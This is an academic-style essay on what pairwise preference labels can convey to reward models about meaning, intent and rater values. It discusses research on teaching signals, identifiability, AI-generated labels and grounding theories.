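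People who are punished seem to think similarly. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people look for the communicative intent behind a punishment, and expect a harmless punishment that conveys the message to work as well as a harmful one.

Two details limit what Ho and colleagues' results imply about comparisons. First, the participants did not all use rewards to mean the same thing. In the first experiment, about 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to say that the path was allowed. A learner would have to work out whether a reward meant "right move" or "permitted place". Second, the test needs a sequence of moves. The researchers note that when the task is a single choice, such as pressing one lever,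 nobody can tell from the feedback whether the teacher is signalling or rewarding. A comparison is a single choice, so these experiments make it plausible that raters use labels as messages but can't show that they do.

### From teaching to paid rating

When people can choose the form of their feedback, they often explain themselves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 104 teachers with 104 learners. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. After each round, the teacher could write anything in a chat window.

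The researchers sorted the messages with an automatic classifier. They found evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent", in 63% of the rounds, descriptive feedback, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued", in 34%, and imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because some rounds contained several kinds. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to simple praise as the learner improved, presumably because both players understood the task by then.

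A comparison label can't include a description. A rater who wants to convey that the light-blue squares are valuable, or that the user wanted something to send, can only choose a reply that fits and hope that the reason becomes clear over many choices. It is also unclear what kind of feedback a label is. Sumers and colleagues class labelling behaviour as good or bad as imperative, because it specifies the right action. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, class preferences as evaluative. "You should have written B" and "B is better than A" are different messages, and the second could be true when both replies are bad. The usual training loss fits the second, since it uses only the difference between the two replies' scores.

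The settings also differ in other ways:

| Setting | What the person judges | Form of feedback | Sees the learner change | Has a stake in its success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first experiment | Single moves by 24 dogs | Slider | No | No, flat payment |
| Ho and colleagues, later experiments | One learner over ten days | Five buttons | Yes | Yes, a promised bonus |
| Sumers and colleagues | Ten rounds of a partner's play | Free text | Yes | Yes, a bonus |
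| Paid comparison | Two replies to a prompt | A choice, sometimes with a strength | Usually not | Usually not |

The first experiment is the closest to paid rating. Its participants judged isolated items, saw no progress and could not earn a bonus, yet nearly all of them created positive reward cycles. An important difference is that they knew they were supposed to be training dogs, while a rater whose instructions mention only "the better reply" may not think of himself as teaching anything.

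Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback that people offer unprompted from feedback they give on request. Crowdworkers' labels are the second kind. When a user of a chat system clicks "thumbs down" without being asked, the decision to respond is informative, because most people respond only when they feel strongly, whereas a paid rater has to respond to every pair she is shown. The chat user also usually wrote the prompt, so her reaction depends directly on her own intent.

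Payment alone does not stop people from communicating, which weakens the objection that crowd work is too artificial to count as communication. The rater has no landlord, doesn't need the email, will never find out whether he misread the request, and answers because he is paid. But the participants in these experiments were also paid crowdworkers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of a station employee who reads out that the London train leaves at 4 pm. She may do so only because it is her job, and may not care whether any passenger believes her, but it would still be odd to deny that she means that the train leaves at 4 pm. The article uses the case as an objection to Grice's first condition, which requires an intention to affect the audience.

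Another of its examples is a student who tells a teacher that the Battle of Waterloo was in 1815. The teacher already knows this, so the student isn't trying to inform her, but he clearly communicates the date. A rater is in the same position when the company includes a pair of replies for which it already has an answer, to check whether he is paying attention. His click is still an answer, even though the company learns nothing new about the replies from it.

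A rater communicates to his employer a judgment about replies to a stranger's request. If he is bored, he can read the prompt carelessly and still answer sincerely. The artificial setting therefore weakens the label more as evidence of users' intents than as a message. Developers can reduce this problem by having people rate replies to their own requests.

### The label as a noisy choice

Even if raters mean something by their labels, standard training doesn't use that intent. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is more likely to pick the reply with the higher score, and no term represents what the rater was trying to communicate.

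Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how this treatment of comparisons fits with other kinds of feedback. They describe many kinds of feedback, though not all, as a choice from a set of options C. The options need not be robot behaviours, so a "grounding function" ψ maps each one to the behaviour that it stands for. This is a narrower use of "grounding" than the philosophical one, because the function only links feedback to behaviour. The probability that a person chooses option c is then

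P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all options c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. In a comparison the options are the two replies, and each stands for itself. With β = 1 the formula becomes exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

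The same formula leads to something more like understanding a message when the options are sentences. For example, a speaker tells a robot, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey the literal instruction by standing still. But a speaker who wanted it to stand still would have said so. If the robot considers what else the speaker could have said, it will conclude that it should go somewhere by land. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues attribute it to the speaker's freedom to choose among sentences.

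"Reward-rational (implicit) choice" points out that a person's choice of feedback type can also show what she wants, and calls this meta-choice. If she can correct a robot, talk to it or switch it off, her decision to switch it off suggests that a correction would not have been enough. A rater who has to click on A or B can't word his own message or choose another type of feedback. He could only have clicked on the other reply, and the Bradley–Terry model already takes that into account.

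Having few options also has an advantage. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a learner according to how well it did relative to what they expected, which the learner can't see. A rater's expectations matter less in a comparison, because the data includes the reply he rejected.

Jeon and colleagues also separate information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. A robot that sees shoes neatly lined up at an entrance can infer that somebody probably took trouble over them and that it shouldn't kick them about, even though nobody lined them up to tell it so. A rater's labels contain both kinds of information. He tells the company that B is better, and over hundreds of choices he may also leak a weakness for bullet points. The Bradley–Terry model gives the reward model no way to tell which of these preferences he would endorse.

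*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still treats comparisons as noisy choices, although it is about how a teacher can select the most informative feedback.

### What happens when a learner reads too much into feedback

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a reason for caution about assuming that a reward model would be better if it treated every label as a lesson. They call a person *literal* if she simply does what she thinks is best, and *pedagogic* if she acts in order to teach. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is observing.

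In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. Pavement is always acceptable. If grass is too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot begins with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, expects this every time if grass is forbidden and half the time if it is allowed, so it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, concludes that grass is certainly forbidden, because she would otherwise have walked on it. If she was merely walking to her goal, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false, while later evidence can still correct the literal robot's estimate.

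Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ the corresponding robots, and U(H, R) how well a pair does at their common task. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁. H₁ by definition does at least as well with R₀, the literal robot, as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher.

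They then tested the robots on behaviour from 60 people who had moved around a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some had played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus from the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, where it should have had the advantage. The proof does not predict this second result, and the difference was not statistically significant.

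Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better description for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified.

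The study's participants gave demonstrations rather than comparisons, and none of them judged text. The proof is more general. It covers any task in which human and learner share a goal, provided that the teacher adapts to a literal learner. Applied to reward models, it supports the view that taking labels literally, as the Bradley–Terry model does, is the safer mistake. A literal learner misses part of the lesson if a rater chose the email to teach something about requests like the user's. But if the rater just liked the email's tone, a pedagogic learner, which assumes he is teaching, could infer a lesson he never intended.

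Some evidence on the other side comes from Sumers and colleagues, who also had people teach three artificial learners by writing to them. One took the messages literally, one added assumptions about how people phrase feedback, and one was a neural network trained on the earlier games. The learner with the added assumptions did better than the other two and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. So looking beyond the literal meaning of feedback can help when the feedback consists of sentences, but a binary label leaves much less to interpret.

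Milli and Dragan also prove that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring the goals behind it. Their example has two possible goals and a signal that people send equally often under either one. An accurate model of the signals therefore gives the two goals even odds whenever the signal appears. A less accurate model wrongly treats the signal as twice as likely under the second goal. Since the second goal is twice as common in the example, and neither model accounts for this, the less accurate model infers the goal better. Developers commonly test reward models on how well they predict raters' choices, but a higher score on that test doesn't guarantee better inferences about what raters or users wanted.

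### Labels from an AI system

In many projects, a language model now does some or all of the rating. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a set of principles, and a language model chooses whichever of two replies fits a principle better. A reward model can train on these labels as it would on human ones, even though no person has read the two replies and reacted to them.

Using a model to label comparisons removes the record of a person's choice that made premise 3 false. If the labelling model has learned only from text, its label is computed from text and doesn't record how anyone understood the user's question about her landlord. The labels may still be useful, since they can make something easier to learn than it was from the original text, but they don't give the reward model a new kind of evidence.

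Labelling models have usually had some training on human feedback, so their labels indirectly reflect how human raters choose. Such a model can apply what it learned to millions of new pairs, but it has no new human reactions to draw on. If people start to use a phrase in a new sense, a human rater who has heard it used that way can choose accordingly, whereas a labelling model has to rely on the old sense unless the prompt explains the new one.

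Replacing human raters with a labelling model also removes their disagreement. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose the email and 25 choose the list. The split may come partly from differences in taste and partly from the two ways of reading "What can I say?" Since M can pair one expression with several intents, a split caused by the two readings is evidence about M. A labelling model may choose the email every time. One can ask it for a probability instead, but that number measures the model's own uncertainty and need not match the proportion of people who read the question each way.

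Some human intent remains in the instructions. Metz and colleagues count written principles as descriptive feedback, which a comparison cannot include. Someone who writes a principle such as "Prefer the reply that gives the user something she can use straight away" states a reason that human raters could only have hinted at over many choices. The writer also means the principle as a message, and intends whoever applies it to act on it for that reason.

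The resulting labels resemble a traffic light, one of Grice's harder cases. Grice is inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but finds it unnatural to say that somebody meant this by it. There still seems to be some reference to somebody's intentions, presumably those of the people who set up the lights. Similarly, an AI system's label can express what the people who wrote the principles wanted, even though none of them saw the two replies being compared, but it can't express a reader's reaction to those replies.

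The training loss on a comparison is the same whether or not a person made the choice. Developers who mix human and non-human labels and want the human ones to count for more therefore have to record which labels came from people.

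## What comparisons can and cannot determine

Suppose a learner has unlimited labels, all from people who read carefully and answer sincerely. It might use them to find out which expressions mean the same thing, what a speaker intended on a particular occasion, or what the raters value. Formal results exist for each of these questions, and the answers differ.

### Which expressions are equivalent

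Bender and Koller's Java example left open whether unit tests contain enough information to learn what code means. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. They imagine a learner that can consult an "assertion oracle", an idealised source of answers about whether two expressions have the same value. For expressions e and e′ in a context κ, which is the text before and after them,

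oracle(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

In arithmetic, the oracle returns 1 for "2+2" and "4", and 0 for "2+2" and "5". Unit tests offer similar information, because programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass. Merrill and colleagues think ordinary text also offers it, though less directly. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions, and people probably say such things more often when they are true. The oracle provides much more of this information than any text, since the learner can query any pair and always gets the right answer. A learner that fails even with the oracle would therefore also fail with text that offers only this kind of information.

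To succeed, the learner has to give every expression a representation, such as a number. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must determine from two representations and the context whether the expressions have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

They prove that emulation is possible for "strongly transparent" languages, such as simple arithmetic, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and uses the oracle to check whether each one equals "2+2". It stops at the first match, which is "4". The searches for "1+3" and "3+1" also stop at "4", so all three expressions are represented by the same number, the position of "4" in the list. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. A similar method works for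 other relations, such as entailment.

The learner can group "2+2" with "4", but it learns nothing else about four. It sorts expressions into groups without connecting any group to something outside language. Merrill and colleagues accept this, writing that if an expression's meaning is the object in the world it refers to, a system without grounding cannot understand that meaning in any direct sense.

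Emulation can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. The proof uses a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number K, which may be infinite. The expression leq() checks whether a written number n is less than K. If K is infinite, leq() is always true, so it is equivalent to "True" everywhere. If K is 1,001, the two expressions are equivalent for every n up to 1,000 and differ after that. Suppose the learner has asked about many values of n, up to 1,000, and the oracle has answered "same" each time. The learner can't tell whether K is infinite or 1,001. If the oracle keeps answering "same" for larger values, K could still be any finite number above the largest n tested.

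This result applies only to perfect emulation, where even one wrong answer about an enormous number counts as failure. If n has an upper limit, the learner can learn all it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect the complexity of natural language to make learning harder.

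### A comparison as an answer about sameness

A comparison can provide the same information as the oracle, though Merrill and colleagues do not discuss preferences and the following construction is not theirs. A prompt contains two expressions in a context and the question "Do these two expressions mean the same here?", and the two replies are "Yes" and "No". If the rater picks the correct reply, the label is the oracle's answer.

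Occasional mistakes by raters do little harm. If each rater is right 80% of the time and errs independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of fifteen 99.6%. The Bradley–Terry model pools labels in a similar way, and only the sign of the gap between the two scores matters here.

The construction depends on these assumptions:

- Raters understand both expressions and pick the reply they think is correct, even if they find the other one more agreeable.
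- They are right more than half the time and don't share the same mistakes. If most of them are wrong about a pair, adding raters makes the wrong majority more certain.
- They speak the same language, in the sense that they would agree on the answer if they made no mistakes.
- The prompt includes any context on which the answer depends.
- The data cover the pairs that the learner needs. Merrill and colleagues' learner chooses its own questions, whereas a reward model usually gets a fixed set.
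- The learner treats the labels as answers about sameness. Merrill and colleagues build this into their learner. A reward model has to get the sense of the question from pretraining or from the pattern of the labels.

The assumption about a shared language matters. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues consider text by many authors with different beliefs, where two sentences count as equivalent if any one author would treat them so. Suppose Ann thinks both sentences are false. Bo may agree, or he may think one of them is true. The oracle answers "same" in either case because Ann's view is enough, so even unlimited questions would not reveal what Bo thinks. Comparison data are better in this respect if developers keep every label, because the share of raters who choose "Yes" then shows that people disagree.

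Under these assumptions, premise 4 is too strong for reward models. If speakers can use two expressions to evoke exactly the same intents, M pairs both expressions with those intents. The labels can reveal that two expressions match in this way, but not what the shared intents are.

Text contains some of the same information as comparisons, so a reward model's advantage over a language model is partly one of degree. But a comparison also includes a rejected reply. A language model sees few statements marked as wrong, much as Gold's learner never saw a string marked as ungrammatical. The label "No" on a pair of expressions provides this kind of negative evidence.

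Comparisons can also test more than sameness. A rater who knows the hidden number K can choose between the replies "K is finite" and "K is infinite". That one choice settles what no finite series of sameness questions could, and if K is finite, further comparisons can narrow down its value. So the impossibility result does not apply to comparisons in general. It applies when comparisons test only whether expressions are equivalent, or when raters know no more than they could learn from the oracle. To learn from the rater's choice about K, the learner would again have to understand the question, including what "finite" means.

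### Recovering an intent without its context

Even a learner that knew the whole relation M would have to work out which intent a speaker had on a given occasion. From the split of uncertainty described earlier, Cheng and Cotterell derive a ceiling on p, the probability that a system working from the utterance alone identifies the intent. With N possible intents,

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(N − 1)

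H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the intent that remains once the utterance is known, including the part that only the context could resolve. Here M is the intent on one occasion, not Bender and Koller's relation. H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the system's guess is right. Since p appears on both sides of the formula, we solve numerically for the largest p that satisfies it.

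Suppose a user has four appointments this week: meetings with her bank and her lawyer, a visit to the dentist and a dinner. She is equally likely to want to change any of them. She writes to her assistant, "Move the meeting to Friday." The message rules out the dentist and the dinner and leaves the two meetings equally likely, so H(M | U) is one bit. No system that sees only the message can be right more than half the time, but with N = 4 the formula gives a looser ceiling of about 0.81.

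The ceiling is correct but loose, because it depends on the amount of uncertainty and not on how that uncertainty is distributed. If one intent had a probability of 81% and the other three about 6% each, the uncertainty would also be one bit, and a system could be right 81% of the time by always guessing the most likely intent. The ceiling has to allow for that case too, so a ceiling well above a system's score doesn't show that the system could do better.

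Cheng and Cotterell tested the ceiling on Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so someone may say the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do *you* have chewing gum?" Of 904,996 short utterances, 20.3% dropped the pronoun. The task was to use the words alone to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. Choosing the stated pronoun when there was one, and "I" otherwise, scored 0.85. Networks trained on the internal states of six language and vision-language models did not do much better. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

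This is good evidence that the words often don't determine the pronoun, but the ceiling may not be a strict limit. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms, the twelve pronouns and the gap. If they computed the ceiling from these forms, it leaves out information from the rest of the sentence, and a listener who used that information could in principle exceed it.

Cheng and Cotterell's other test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips, for instance as "Darkish red", and a listener picks it out. They kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener succeeded and asked how often a network could recover the colour from the description without seeing the chips. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour in a space where each of three coordinates runs from 0 to 1. They estimated a ceiling of 0.70 on accuracy, and every model stayed below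 it. To derive the ceiling, they divided the colours into bins and assumed that an answer close to the true colour always falls into the true colour's bin, which is false near the border between two bins. The figure is therefore better read as an estimate than as a proved limit.

### A rater who knows the context

Suppose the assistant gives two replies to "Move the meeting to Friday", one moving the bank meeting and the other moving the meeting with the lawyer. The rater can see the user's calendar, which shows that the lawyer is away on Friday, and so prefers the reply that moves the bank meeting. For this training item, the label determines which meeting the message refers to, which the message alone does not.

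When another user sends the same words, the reward model again has only those words and perhaps a reply from the policy. If the policy saw only the message, its reply adds no information about what the user wanted. Many labels of this kind can help the reward model reach the best accuracy the words allow, but they can't raise that limit. If the labels show that users who write this message mean the bank meeting 70% of the time, the reward model can be right 70% of the time. But in that case the message never left the two meetings equally likely, and 70% was the best possible score all along.

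Developers can remove the doubt by writing the context into the prompt. If the prompt includes the calendar, both the rater and the reward model have the information that the lawyer is away. If the rater bases a label on information that the reward model never receives, the label acts as noise or, worse, may teach the model a general preference for moving bank meetings.

The distinction also explains how Cheng and Cotterell can remark that human feedback signals communicative success and still conclude that no supervision lifts the limit. The remark is about what a learner can find out during training, while the conclusion is about what anyone can infer from a particular utterance. A reward model could learn much of M from its raters and still be unable to tell which meeting this user has in mind. Cheng and Cotterell did not isolate the effect of preference training. The two of their six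 models that had been tuned to follow instructions had also been trained on images. They leave it to later work to derive limits for models that receive extra context, such as a developer's standing instructions.

### What 70% of the raters chose

So far the raters have known the right answer and chosen it. Suppose instead that the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and 70% of raters prefer the reply "Sydney" to the correct reply, "Canberra". The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels by giving "Sydney" a reward that is higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

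Perhaps the raters value truth and 70% of them are mistaken about the capital, or perhaps they know the answer but prefer names they have often heard. Both explanations predict the same labels on this item. But if somebody told the raters that the capital is Canberra, only raters who value truth would change their choice.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies the information in comparisons as the probability that one reply beats the other, for each prompt and each pair of replies that raters compared. If raters prefer one reply 70% of the time, collecting more labels for that pair would make the estimate more exact but would not show why they prefer it.

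The data also leave some gaps between scores undetermined. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 100 to the scores of both A and B doesn't change the prediction for either pair. A neural network will usually assign some gap between A and C based on features the replies share, but the labels don't show whether that gap is right. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of comparisons links the replies that matter in a later test, which they call connectivity. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested all of them on general requests from one of the four. The model trained on that set reached 82% accuracy, the one trained on a well-connected set reached 78%, and the two trained on sets that focus on safety reached 74% and 75%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure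 agreement with that model and not directly with people.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that when no set of scores reproduces the probabilities, training approaches the closest pattern that scores can produce. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not, even though the learned scores approached the same target in both cases.

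*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more replies. The survey gives no example, but suppose half of the raters rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it also would if the raters ranked the replies at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the first case ranks B highest.

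Telling a split between two readings of a prompt from random disagreement matters for meaning, because only the split is evidence about M. Rankings contain information that helps tell them apart, but developers lose it when they break the rankings into separate pairs. They can keep it by recording which choices came from the same person.

### Attention and defaults

Carelessness adds a third account of the Sydney labels. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice with three quantities:

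log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × value gap

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B. The value gap is how much better A would seem after proper thought. Attention is how strongly the value gap influences the choice. The default covers every other influence, such as the order of the replies or a liking for a familiar format.

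The log-odds for "Sydney" over "Canberra" are 0.85. With a default of zero and attention of 1, the value gap is 0.85, which means raters consider "Sydney" the better reply. But a default of 1.85, attention of 0.5 and a value gap of −2 also give 0.85, and in that case the raters would firmly prefer "Canberra" if they thought about it. Xing proves that for any assumed values and attention levels, some set of defaults fits the choices exactly. A larger network or a better statistical method can't remove the ambiguity, because all these explanations predict the same choices.

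A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure what developers want. If attention is constant and each reply has its own default, as a familiar name might, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but each reply's score includes its default. An even split may mean that the replies are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way raters rarely notice, such as a subtle error in otherwise fluent advice.

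When attention varies between pairs, training can reverse the order of two replies. Suppose A is the best reply, B the second best and C the worst. Raters barely notice that A is better than the other two, so only 52.5% prefer it in each comparison. They notice more easily that B is better than C, and 62% prefer B. All three majorities are correct, but if the pairs are sampled equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and zero for C. B scores highest because its clear win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

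Xing looked for signs of such patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the part of the log-odds that no single set of scores could represent was 4.2%, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant but lowered predictive accuracy only slightly. The votes came from many people and prompts, and pooling them may have produced the pattern even if no voter's attention lapsed.

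In a second study of 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. The task involved perception rather than preference, but it suggests that developers could learn something from recording how long raters take, which comparison labels leave out.

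### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2017 that the problem extends beyond comparisons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* explains a person's behaviour using a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns wants into actions and includes her false beliefs, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if applying p to R produces it.

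For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help identify the reward function.

The usual response to such results is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this does not rule out absurd ones. A rater who chooses "Sydney" might want nothing at all and choose it regardless. He might want only to choose "Sydney" and be perfectly rational. Or he might want to avoid choosing it and always do the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what a rater wants and how his wants lead to choices. They prove that absurd explanations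 like these are close to the simplest possible. A realistic explanation has to specify what the rater believes and how each of his biases works, which probably takes a longer program.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish an account from its reverse. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and acts against what she wants. The second pair is about as simple as the first. The Bradley–Terry model excludes this reversal by assuming that raters tend to choose the reply they value more, which is sensible but doesn't come from the labels.

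The argument's weak point is its claim that realistic accounts are complex. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as the varied effects of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay. The proofs about simplicity also require a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen account is short. But the main point doesn't depend on either assumption, because the proof that every reward function fits some planner doesn't involve simplicity.

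Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. In the Sydney case, it is natural to assume that someone who answers a factual question wants to give a true answer. If we assume this, the 70% are mistaken, but otherwise they may simply like the sound of "Sydney".

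### Using what raters believe

One way to make progress is to find out what the raters believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each piece of AI behaviour by a list of features, and assume that a person values it by adding up the value of each feature times its strength. The person's feedback depends on the features she *believes* are present, while the true worth of the behaviour depends on those that are:

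feedback = Σ (believed strength × value)
true worth = Σ (actual strength × value)

If we know both the believed and actual strengths, we can work out the values from the feedback and use them to calculate the true worth.

In one example, a person judges blocks of code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses a vulnerability in one block and sees none in the others. Her feedback therefore contains no information about how she values vulnerabilities, and a reward function that rewards them fits it as well as one that penalizes them.

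The observer can correct her mistake without asking her to look again if she also judges a block whose vulnerability she notices. Suppose she gives −3 to that block, which is otherwise valid, and +1 to the block with the hidden vulnerability, which she believes is merely valid. A vulnerability is then worth −3 − 1 = −4 to her, so by her own standards the second block is worth 1 − 4 = −3.

Lang and Forré prove that the method works in general if the features a person believes she sees, across all her judgments, cover every combination that can occur. But they assume that an observer knows the person's beliefs and, in the main version of the theory, receives numerical ratings. They also point out that one can trivially describe any feedback with a single feature called "goodness", but this would not help, because knowing how much goodness each behaviour contains is the whole problem. They propose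 using AI models to approximate human beliefs but do not test this.

In the Sydney case, developers could separately ask the raters which city they believe is the capital. If the raters who chose "Sydney" are the same ones who name Sydney as the capital, they probably value truth. If many of them name Canberra, something else influenced their choice. The comparison labels don't contain this evidence, and using it still requires assuming that people report their beliefs honestly.

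Economists face the same problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods for inferring preferences from what people do over time, and stress that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Researchers can infer beliefs when they know the reward. For example, tennis players' choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances of winning. Researchers can also infer rewards if they assume that beliefs are correct. That assumption would be a mistake here, because a researcher who assumed that the raters know the capital would conclude from their choice of "Sydney" that they don't care about truth.

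### The likeness to words and the world

A text can also fit several accounts of what its words refer to. A learner might know a town only from a guidebook, which says that the harbour is west of the church and the mill is west of the harbour. The learner can draw a map that fits every sentence, but the mirror image fits equally well if "west" refers to east, "left" to right, and so on. Reversing both the map and the words leaves every sentence true, just as reversing both what a person wants and how she acts on it leaves her choices unchanged.

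The likeness has limits. A text-only learner could resolve its doubt about west and east by seeing the harbour and the church, which would show which map is right. But watching more of a person's behaviour cannot rule out the reversed account of her wants, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who has seen everything she would do. A reward model therefore needs assumptions about raters, which its developers supply through the training formula.

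The consequences of choosing the wrong account also differ. A learner with the mirror-image map writes the same sentences about the town as one with the correct map. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, makes a similar point about rival scientific theories: if they make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use to predict. The same is true of a reward model used only to predict labels, but developers also use its scores to train a policy. The policy should say "Canberra" if raters value truth and "Sydney" if they value familiarity. Standard training rewards whatever the raters chose, so the policy learns to say "Sydney" in both cases.

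Agreement among raters is better evidence about what a prompt means than about whether a reply is true, because the meanings of words depend on how people use them. If most English speakers started calling a different city "Sydney", that would eventually become the city's name. But Sydney would not become Australia's capital, however many raters believed it was. A comparison label does not record whether the raters agreed about the prompt's meaning or the reply's truth.

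## Whether raters' contact with the world reaches the reward model

Suppose a user asks how to tell whether an egg is fresh. One reply says that a fresh egg sinks in water, and the other says that it floats. A rater who has tried this at home correctly picks the first. Her choice depends on how eggs behave, but the reward model receives only the two replies and a label. The label may connect the reward model with eggs or only with her opinion of the two replies, depending partly on what gives words their meaning. On some theories, a system can learn meaning without a connection to things like eggs, so it doesn't need raters to provide one. Other theories require that connection, which raters might provide.

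### Theories on which text may be enough

Some theories identify a word's meaning with its relations to other words or concepts. On this view, knowing what "sell" means is mostly knowing that if Kim sold Lee a bicycle, Lee bought it and Kim no longer owns it. Piantadosi and Hill applied this view to language models in 2022. According to Gubelmann's *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), they argue that a system can have meaning without reference, and they take the performance of language models as evidence that the models learn the roles that concepts play.

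On this view premise 1 is false, so Bender and Koller's argument fails for language models as well as for reward models. Comparisons add only a little. The label on the egg replies strengthens the link between "fresh" and "sinks" and counts against "floats", but ordinary text already contains the correct link many times. The rater's experience with eggs doesn't matter, because a rater who had read the fact in a cookbook would have picked the same reply. But the view seems to leave out how words connect to what they refer to. Merrill and colleagues' learner can group "2+2" with "4" without connecting either to a number. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that such a learner lacks only reference, but that leaves open whether raters help to supply it.

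Gubelmann thinks that meaning lies in norms of use. On this view, language is a social practice, and meaning comes from conventions about correct and incorrect use, typically of whole speech acts rather than single words. He contrasts this with the view that language is a system of symbols that get their meaning from a mapping onto things outside language. He argues that the problem of connecting symbols with the world arises only for people who hold a mapping theory, or who think that a mind or machine works by manipulating symbols in an inner language. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was criticizing the inner-language idea when he described the problem in 1990.

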